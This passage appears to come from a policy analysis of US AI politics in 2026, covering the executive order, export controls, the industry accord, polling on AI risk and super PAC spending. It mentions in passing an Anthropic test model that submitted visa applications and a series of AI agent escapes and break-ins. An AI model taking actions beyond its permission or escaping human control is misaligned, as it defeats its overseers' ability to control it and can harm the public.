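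The drafting history suggests that industry's views counted. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a May draft that allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The White House invited leading AI executives to a signing of the May draft, then abruptly postponed the event, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and gives no comparable role to safety groups, universities or anyone else outside government.

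Early reactions to the order focused on its oversight being voluntary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order created a framework for real oversight but failed to make it mandatory. Another analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have made it mandatory without a statute to support it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

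Ten days after the signing, the administration used another tool, export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let the models return on July 1 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of customers vetted by federal officials, but said it did not want this to become the normal procedure (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

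Observers with different politics drew the same conclusion. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) saw the OpenAI case as the answer to whether the government had singled Anthropic out. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same argument about the order. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* added that the administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

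This was a strange success for safety advocates. Some of them had spent years arguing that a government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, and the US government had now done so to Anthropic, which funds much of their political work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and suggested that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than any danger. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also attributed much of it to personality clashes. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem, while a White House official said the administration had no choice. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right, because the government has published neither a standard nor a finding.

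The companies' own access was less secure than they had thought. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the technology industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was "reeling" by late June, and that some in it missed Biden-style regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* used the term "shadow AI policy" for interventions in individual companies without written rules. By the blocking test, hardly anyone outside the government was an insider that month.

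### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The companies had regained their position as insiders by September. On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The firms agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time." NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that companies already did some of this or had promised it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

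Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This was the closest this White House had come to inviting safety advocates in.

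Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches and other incidents. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the leaders told companies that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

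After a series of escapes by AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports were not enough. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. Michael's system could grow into that, but for now no new law requires companies to report, so a company that stays silent is only breaking a promise.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thought the task force would probably let the six companies set up a body to write their own safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicted that, left to themselves, the companies would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. Nguyen found this list too narrow, but it is very close to safety advocates'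 original concerns. He proposed that civil society groups nominate an organization to speak for them, which implies that they had no such representative in October.

So the government and the companies have taken up much of the advocates' subject while leaving the advocates outside. Without access, advocates learn the details of tests and audits after they are decided, if at all. They cannot object beforehand that a test covers hacking and ignores biology, or that an auditor paid by the developer needs protection from being fired. This exclusion is easy to mistake for renewed access because the official vocabulary is now so familiar.

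CAISI's condition makes the problem worse, because advocates once had direct access to that office. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its tests may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check them or tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker was in favor.

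The policies can still be useful. A 30-day review that catches a dangerous flaw reduces risk no matter who thought of it. But advocates should be careful about counting on policies that depend on one administration's preferences, since they relied on such policies in 2023 and lost them.

### Leaving the laboratories

The other inside position is a job at a frontier company, where employees see unreleased models and can object before the company makes a decision. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On October 8 Bengio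 published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

People who leave can speak freely, and the public tends to listen to someone who has given up a high salary. Coxon's departure drew a great deal of attention to AI risk, but also scrutiny of Coxon. By September 10, the conservative site Townhall had published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which promised readers a more complicated version of events.

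The case for staying at an AI company is that employees can sometimes block its decisions. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Greg Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation to Leading the Future because of a backlash among OpenAI staff. No safety group in Washington did anything so direct that autumn. But a donation is easier to stop than a training run, and those who stay have to judge whether the same pressure would work on a model worth billions. Each resignation also leaves fewer people inside to apply that pressure.

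### What status implies for widening the conflict

Under Schattschneider's rule, a group with 5% of the influence over a decision needs far less support from newcomers to increase its share than a group with 40%. Going public can widen that difference, because it can annoy the officials who give the group access. Suppose those officials stop listening, the group's original influence passes to its opponents, and newcomers bring twice as much influence as there was at the start. The group that had 40% now needs 60% of the newcomers' influence to regain its original share, while the group that had 5% needs 7.5%. An outsider can therefore misjudge the public quite badly and still gain share.

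The advocates' caution in 2023 was defensible, because they had real access and no strong reason to think the public would be more receptive than Biden's staff. But that defense is weaker now, because the access was worth less than it seemed. It never let them block anything, and a single executive order undid most of what it produced. A group that will probably lose its access at the next election has less reason to protect it by staying quiet.

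In late 2026, most safety advocates have little to lose at the White House, including groups still waiting to hear from the Super Intelligence Force. The exceptions are people who still have access, such as Anthropic's executives, researchers inside the laboratories and any remaining staff at CAISI. Advocates have more to lose in Congress, because all three December bills contain proposals they have made, and new committee chairs will need help with the wording in January. An advocate who spends February negotiating the definition of a covered model with a committee's lawyers has something to lose from a public fight with that committee.

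## Whether the public agrees with safety advocates and how much it cares

Most safety advocates have little access left to lose at the White House, so they risk little by widening the conflict if the public is even somewhat friendlier to them than the administration is. Polls suggest that it is much friendlier. But a poll can measure whether people lean toward caution or speed, how much they care about the issue, or whether they support a particular remedy, and a strong result on one is weak evidence about the others. A voter may think AI is moving too fast but not consider it when voting, and may also oppose a new federal regulator.

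In the model of newcomers, the direction of public opinion gives a first estimate of *p*, the share of new influence that goes to the advocates. Salience, or how much people care about the issue, affects how much influence each new person brings. Support for a remedy affects whether *p* falls once people are debating an actual bill.

### Which way opinion leans

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

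Most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, and this majority does not seem to depend on forcing people to answer. People often pick an answer even on subjects they have never thought about, and Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. On some questions about AI, about a fifth choose "not sure" when Pew offers that answer. When Pew offered it in a February 2026 question about the pace of AI, 16% chose it, while 63% answered "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly," according to Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

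Question wording affects the share of people who answer positively about AI more than the share who answer negatively. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and let them answer "equally." 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% said "equally." In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

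Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, also covered the danger that worries safety advocates most. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the much-quoted total of 73%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do, so the total doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. The 38% who were very concerned, still a large share, are probably a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously.

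In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Safety advocates want models tested for both dangers, so either answer is useful to them, but a campaign only about rogue AI would address the main worry of the smaller group.

Much of the shift toward concern happened early. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 52% again in June 2026. Young adults became more negative later. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of people under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year before.

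### How much people care

How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on the question. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, collected the low figures in the last week of October. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important to their vote, putting the topic in a tie for 19th place. The economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. A few days later, 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

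These results can all be accurate. The Times question suggested no subjects and allowed each person one answer. The exit poll named the subject and asked voters to rate it, and they could rate any number of factors as major. Among 1,000 voters who matched both polls, fewer than five would put AI or data centers first, while 560 would rate them crucial or major. At least 555 would therefore care about the subject but care more about something else.

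Allowing only one answer also hides concern about AI within other issues. Hashim and colleagues argued that AI feeds into worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks may tell the Times that the economy is the main issue, and the result won't show that AI was the reason. The exit poll instead overstates concern, because people tend to agree that a serious-sounding subject matters when an interviewer raises it, and because its question also combined AI with data centers.

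Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue for them. This suggests that those voters rate the issue highly, but it isn't evidence that they would abandon their usual party over it.

The low figures are less discouraging than they look, because most issues that politicians spend their careers on also get very small numbers when people can give only one answer. In the Times poll of battleground states, AI drew less than 1% but ranked above crime, gun policies and racism. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, it ranked above education.

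### How a few voters can decide a close race

Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of pro-safety super PACs, argues that campaigns win by combining groups of voters who feel strongly, even when those voters are few. Hashim and colleagues, who quote Carson, make the same point using guns and abortion as examples. They say most voters have never ranked either issue in their top five, but each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

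Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race. If nobody considered AI, the incumbent would win by 151,000 to 149,000. The challenger promises a law requiring outside tests of frontier models and the incumbent opposes it. For 3% of voters, or 9,000 people, this decides their vote. They would otherwise have split evenly, but now 70% of them choose the challenger. The margin changes by:

2 × 300,000 × 0.03 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 3,600 votes

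The factor of two is there because each person who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. The challenger wins by 150,800 to 149,200.

The challenger loses under the Times figure. If only 0.5% of voters, or 1,500 people, decide based on AI, and all of them choose the challenger, the margin moves by 1,500 votes and the incumbent still wins by 500. The 3% figure is also a generous estimate of how many voters decide based on AI, because people who think AI is the country's biggest problem do not necessarily vote on it.

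To change the margin, voters who feel strongly must also be people who would otherwise have voted differently. If 65% of the 9,000 already favored the challenger for other reasons, raising that share to 70% moves the margin by only 900 votes. Voters who feel strongly on the other side, such as electricians with jobs at a data center, would reduce that gain further.

Voters who care moderately could matter just as much. In the same district, 56% would be 168,000 people. If the issue led a net 1% of them to switch to the challenger, the margin would move by 3,360 votes, which would also be enough to win. Advocates can therefore seek support from both a small devoted following and a mildly worried majority, though they would need different campaigns to reach each.

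A candidate can also avoid the problem by adopting the opponent's position. The issue then doesn't affect who wins, and the advocates may still get what they wanted. Something like this happened in the June primary that Alex Bores lost, since the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

### Support for particular rules

Large majorities say they want regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found in a nationally representative survey that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% opposed it. Gallup found a similar result in 2025, when 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

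Questions that mention a drawback are usually better than questions that don't, because people will agree to almost anything that has no drawbacks. But the drawback in these two questions is slower AI development, which is part of the appeal for most Americans because they already think AI is developing too fast.

Most people have so far kept supporting caution when polls raise a more serious concern, losing ground to a rival, which is the industry's favorite argument. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favored careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When a Quinnipiac question mentioned the forefront of innovation, safety still led 81% to 14% (International Business Times, 2026, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*). In an Associated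 Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

None of these questions asked people to give up anything of their own, such as a chatbot they use every day or cheaper software. An industry campaign against a testing law could warn of such losses, as the companies behind Proposition 22 did. Current polls don't show how many of the 86% would keep their view after such a campaign.

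"Independent safety standards" could also describe rules with very different effects, such as a license before release, outside testing, or an auditor the company hires. People who support the phrase have not said which of these they want, or whether a company that meets the standard should still be liable for damage. Balara found little agreement even on who should regulate AI, which is a practical problem for the three December bills because they would all create a new regulator.

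Polls on a pause show most clearly how much the alternatives offered to respondents matter. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked a yes-or-no question about pausing systems that outperform humans at most tasks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also asked about a pause without offering alternatives. Quinnipiac offered a stop as one of four choices about the pace of development. An older poll, described in Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, gave respondents an argument for each side before asking for their view.

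| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favor |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
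| Verasight, January 2024 | Speed up for the benefits, slow down for safety, or neither | 47% slow down, 24% speed up, 29% neither |

Support for stopping AI development falls by more than half when slowing it down is one of the choices. The polls come from different years, but people did not become less worried about AI between 2025 and 2026, so the choices offered are the more likely explanation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

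In a referendum where a pause was the only option, advocates could start with the support of around two-thirds of voters, before any advertising against them. But legislatures nearly always have a milder bill available, and most of those supporters would be content with it.

It is harder to tell from these results how many people want a ban on superintelligence. A pause "until safety is proven" appeals both to people who expect proof next year and to people who think it will never come, and only the second group wants what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants.

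A Politico poll shows how easily such results can be overstated. It asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reports that 62% would stop and hope other laboratories did too, while 38% would carry on. Wilkins concluded that the vast majority would end the whole AI buildout if they could, but the question told people to assume the danger was real. The 38% who would continue anyway are at least as striking, and perhaps they expected their competitors to do the same.

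Public opinion is most settled on data centers, which people can easily picture. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of people who had just voted opposed local data centers. We can't infer from these questions about local construction how many people would support a national moratorium, and we can infer even less about support for testing the AI systems that run in data centers.

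### Whether warnings of extinction mobilize people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that talking about extinction had failed to mobilize the public. Google users rarely searched for "AI extinction," even after the open letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to the suicides of teenagers. In June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI also came low on the list of important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment.

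They offered three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child getting into trouble with a chatbot more easily than a machine takeover, which resembles nothing the parent has experienced.

They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. Jobs scored highest and children next. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst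 theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages well because people can't give everything a high score, but for the same reason it can't show that a message fails. The last-placed theme might still move many people who would never hear a message about jobs. The test also recorded what people said would make them act, rather than whether they acted. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss may therefore prompt less action than its winning score suggests.

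Autumn 2026, when the AI agents' break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation occurred, provided a harder test. Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that the risk of AI escaping human control, "once the stuff of science fiction," was becoming a more pressing concern. One campaign ad in Montana showed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. The campaign presumably thought this message would appeal to voters.

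This counts against the paper's strongest claim, that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. But it fits the paper's argument that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to viewers already knowing what had happened to Hiroshima. The break-ins were a far smaller event, but they gave people a real example of AI out of control.

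Public opinion changed less than public attention did. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 53% in September. In May, YouGov (2026) had already found that 71% said AI was advancing too fast, so the 64% in the Associated Press poll doesn't indicate a surge. However, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that fear of extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals, though not among conservatives.

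The very low New York Times/Siena figure is also from late October, after weeks of this coverage. Most Democratic campaigns that raised the subject seem to have judged it safer to focus on data centers, a more immediate grievance. Hashim and colleagues found that the party's published messaging mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key House races, and the usual attack was that the Republican had voted for tax breaks for data center developers.

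## How pro-industry super PACs work and who opposes them

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few choose candidates based on the issue, so campaign spending can influence legislators. A legislator who supports a testing law wins mild approval from many voters, but that may not be enough to offset the effect if a super PAC then spends $10 million to defeat that legislator.

### The method and its model

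A pro-industry super PAC first raises far more money than any one candidate could match. Its donors announce the total early, often before deciding where most of it will go, so that legislators know about it. The super PAC then spends heavily against one well-known opponent, from which other legislators can infer that they might be targeted too. It also supports many candidates in both parties who will probably win anyway, so that it has allies in the next Congress whichever party controls it.

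Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, used this method in the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes its model as raising a huge sum, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Two Senate candidates it opposed that year, Katie Porter of California and Sherrod Brown of Ohio, both Democrats, lost. Early in the year, Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements against Porter, which did not mention cryptocurrency. It later spent about $40 million against Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

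CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's total spending at $200 million and credits it with a major law on stablecoins (digital coins tied to the value of a currency) and progress on a broader bill. But Trump had also promised to help the industry, and his party won both chambers, so we can't tell how much the spending contributed. Cryptocurrency was also an easier subject than AI because few voters had strong opinions about it, so legislators who gave in to Fairshake ran little risk of angering voters.

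### How five attacks can influence hundreds of legislators

Suppose a fund has $50 million and a serious attack costs $10 million, so it can attack five legislators. Each attack lowers the target's chance of re-election by 30 percentage points. Supporting a popular AI safety bill raises a legislator's chance by 1 point.

If 20 legislators support the bill and the fund picks five of them at random, each has a 25% chance of being a target. The expected loss is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, for a gain of 1, so a cautious legislator stays quiet. If 300 support it, the chance of an attack falls to 1.7% and the expected loss to 0.5 points, so support is worthwhile. The two effects balance when the number of supporters is:

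(5 attacks × 30 points lost) / 1 point gained = 150

Supporters protect one another when there are more than 150 of them, but below that number each has a reason to drop out, and each one who does increases the danger to the rest. The fund can therefore keep 300 sympathetic legislators silent without attacking most of them, as long as each expects the others to stay silent too. It may also do better by not spending its money, because after paying for five attacks it can't threaten a sixth.

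The threat weakens quickly if the attacks do less damage than expected. If targets lose only 10 points, the break-even point falls to 50 supporters. It also falls to 50 if voters come to care more about AI and the gain from supporting the bill rises to 3 points. If both happen, 17 supporters are enough. If an attack makes its target famous and brings in donations and volunteers, other legislators may start to see being attacked as an advantage.

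A real fund would choose its targets deliberately and would probably attack the bill's author, so the method mainly discourages politicians from being the first to propose a safety bill. Widening the conflict can help, because a politician who expects voters to notice and reward such a bill has more reason to take that risk.

The threat of industry spending can also bring in people who had stayed out of the dispute. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, started giving to candidates after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He told Curi (*AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026) that he didn't want the AI industry to repeat crypto's success in the 2024 elections. Other donors told her that they cared less about any particular policy than about keeping industry money from silencing candidates.

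### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the network as a push against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. According to Citation Needed, which tracks political money, the network explicitly copied Fairshake and shares a strategist with it.

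The main committee rarely buys advertisements itself. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) used federal filings to show that it has given $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements and does not have to disclose its donors. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries. A high win rate is expected because the network mostly backs likely winners.

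The network's total resources are uncertain. In April its organizers said that they and their affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, cited a total of just over $75 million, which the research group OpenSecrets had counted from federal filings. Koltai later gave a figure of $125 million. The OpenSecrets figure fits the accounts better. Subtracting the roughly $52 million that the main committee has paid out leaves $23 million, which is consistent with the more than $20 million in cash that the network reported in October. The larger totals probably include promises and money held by the nonprofit.

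The network wants federal law to override state AI laws, but it does not oppose every rule. CNBC reported that it supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after the governor had obtained weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. CNBC also reported that the network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a legislator who had wanted the stronger version. The network therefore tried to punish him over the difference between two drafts of a safety law.

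The super PAC's troubles became public in autumn 2026. Greg Brockman withheld $25 million after the backlash at OpenAI, half of what he and his wife had promised, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He told staff that the super PAC was "so much of a distraction," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The network then reported no new donations for the third quarter.

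Conway, a major Democratic donor, also regretted giving, according to a colleague whom Hashim and Irwin cite. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) recounts that Conway had already been furious with his allies at Fairshake in the summer of 2024 over a $12 million advertising purchase. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. A fund that wants support from both parties can hardly avoid this, because helping one party's candidate in a close general election hurts the other party.

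The super PACs' spending disclosures are also in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found Think Big had paid $21.3 million to one newly created Delaware company and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to another. Because the payments for advertising, media placement and consulting went to these companies, the filings don't show who did the work. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future has called its tactics legal. The Federal Election Commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

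### Meta in the states

Meta has put its political money mainly into state politics. In August 2025 it confirmed a super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through it, according to Particle News. It then added the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and separate committees for Republicans and Democrats.

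Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, so a company is most likely to face a binding one in the states. State races are also cheaper. If a serious attack on a state legislator costs $500,000, the $10 million that pays for one attack on a member of Congress would pay for 20. With the same 30-point loss and 1-point gain as before, supporters of a bill would need 600 colleagues to be safe, and California's legislature has only 120 members. A state legislator who leads on AI safety may therefore be more exposed than a member of Congress.

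Leading the Future is also active in the states. WYSU reported that it had funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Pro-safety groups have followed it into state races, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes super PACs on both sides of the issue trying to influence them.

### Advertisements about something else

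Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against congressional candidates. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA." In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future funded both advertisements, and neither mentioned AI.

The pro-safety side also campaigned on issues other than AI. In Texas, one of Public First's committees supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supported the Democrat Colin Allred, with opposite messages about Trump and none about AI. NBC News had noticed the pattern in February, when the AI groups' early advertisements dealt with immigration enforcement, Trump and health care, and said that interest groups in other fields also do this.

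One obvious reason pro-industry super PACs leave AI out of their ads is that campaigns talk about what moves votes, and hardly any voters name AI as their main concern. Mentioning AI could also hurt the candidates they support. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC, Bot Mutiny reports. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against such candidates, paid for the poll, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect, but a consultant who had seen it would still keep AI out of the ads.

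The advertisements and the filings reach different audiences. Voters in Utah see a message about Trump, while legislators and their staff read in the political press that AI investors paid for it. Voters can decide the race without thinking about AI, while legislators learn that opposing the industry can draw spending against them. In Schattschneider's terms, the spending turns the public's attention to another subject and keeps the dispute over AI among the people already in it. An election about Trump is the kind of larger, unrelated conflict that he warned could bury a cause.

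This describes an effect but doesn't prove that anyone planned it. The industry also pays for some open argument about AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would run ads supporting federal rather than state regulation. The ads could reach many voters, but the group doesn't use them to ask anyone to choose a candidate based on the issue.

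The same tactic has a drawback for safety advocates. An advertisement about immigration may elect an ally, but that ally can't claim that voters wanted a testing law. Public First's first advertisements did address AI. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that in February they supported a child-safety bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and praised Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries. Neither message was about the risk of losing control of AI, but viewers at least learned that AI policy was at stake.

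### The committees on the other side

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First copied much of its rival's structure. A nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three committees: a bipartisan super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. According to Koltai's figures, the nonprofit has given them about $24 million.

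By the end of June, the nonprofit Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favored regulation. This is some evidence that attacking candidates can help their allies raise money, though it comes from a group with an interest in looking popular. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors either.

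Guardrails Alliance began in June as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. Its organizers want to make AI industry money a political liability. By October, it and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million. That month it announced $1.2 million in spending against three candidates whom Leading the Future supported, including Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat (Curi, 2026, in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Some Democrats objected that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

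Guardrails Alliance wants candidates to fear the industry's help, much as Leading the Future wants them to fear supporting regulation. Shaunna Thomas, the executive director of Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the group's success depended partly on whether people clearly understood AI money as a central reason for a candidate's defeat. Unlike the industry's committees, the group therefore has to talk about AI in public.

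QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* takes a similar approach, with more than 50 groups asking politicians to reject Leading the Future. Such a pledge has limited force because a super PAC spends independently, so a candidate receives no money to return and can only denounce the spending.

Tomorrow Together launched in October and announced $4 million in spending. Two Democratic operatives, Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, lead it, and all six of its targets were Republicans. Gage classes it and Guardrails Alliance as AI populists, who care more about who controls the technology than about catastrophe. Trackers count both groups' money as pro-safety, but their donors may not want the same laws as Public First's donors.

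| Network | Main sources of money | Money raised | Spending on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors, the Brockmans | Over $140 million by its own count, about $75 million in filings | $36.0 million |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Over $110 million | Mostly in state races |
| Public First | Anthropic, AI company employees, undisclosed donors | Over $80 million by June, then $20 million more from Anthropic | $26.8 million |
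| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions | $11.7 million | $1.2 million by mid-October |
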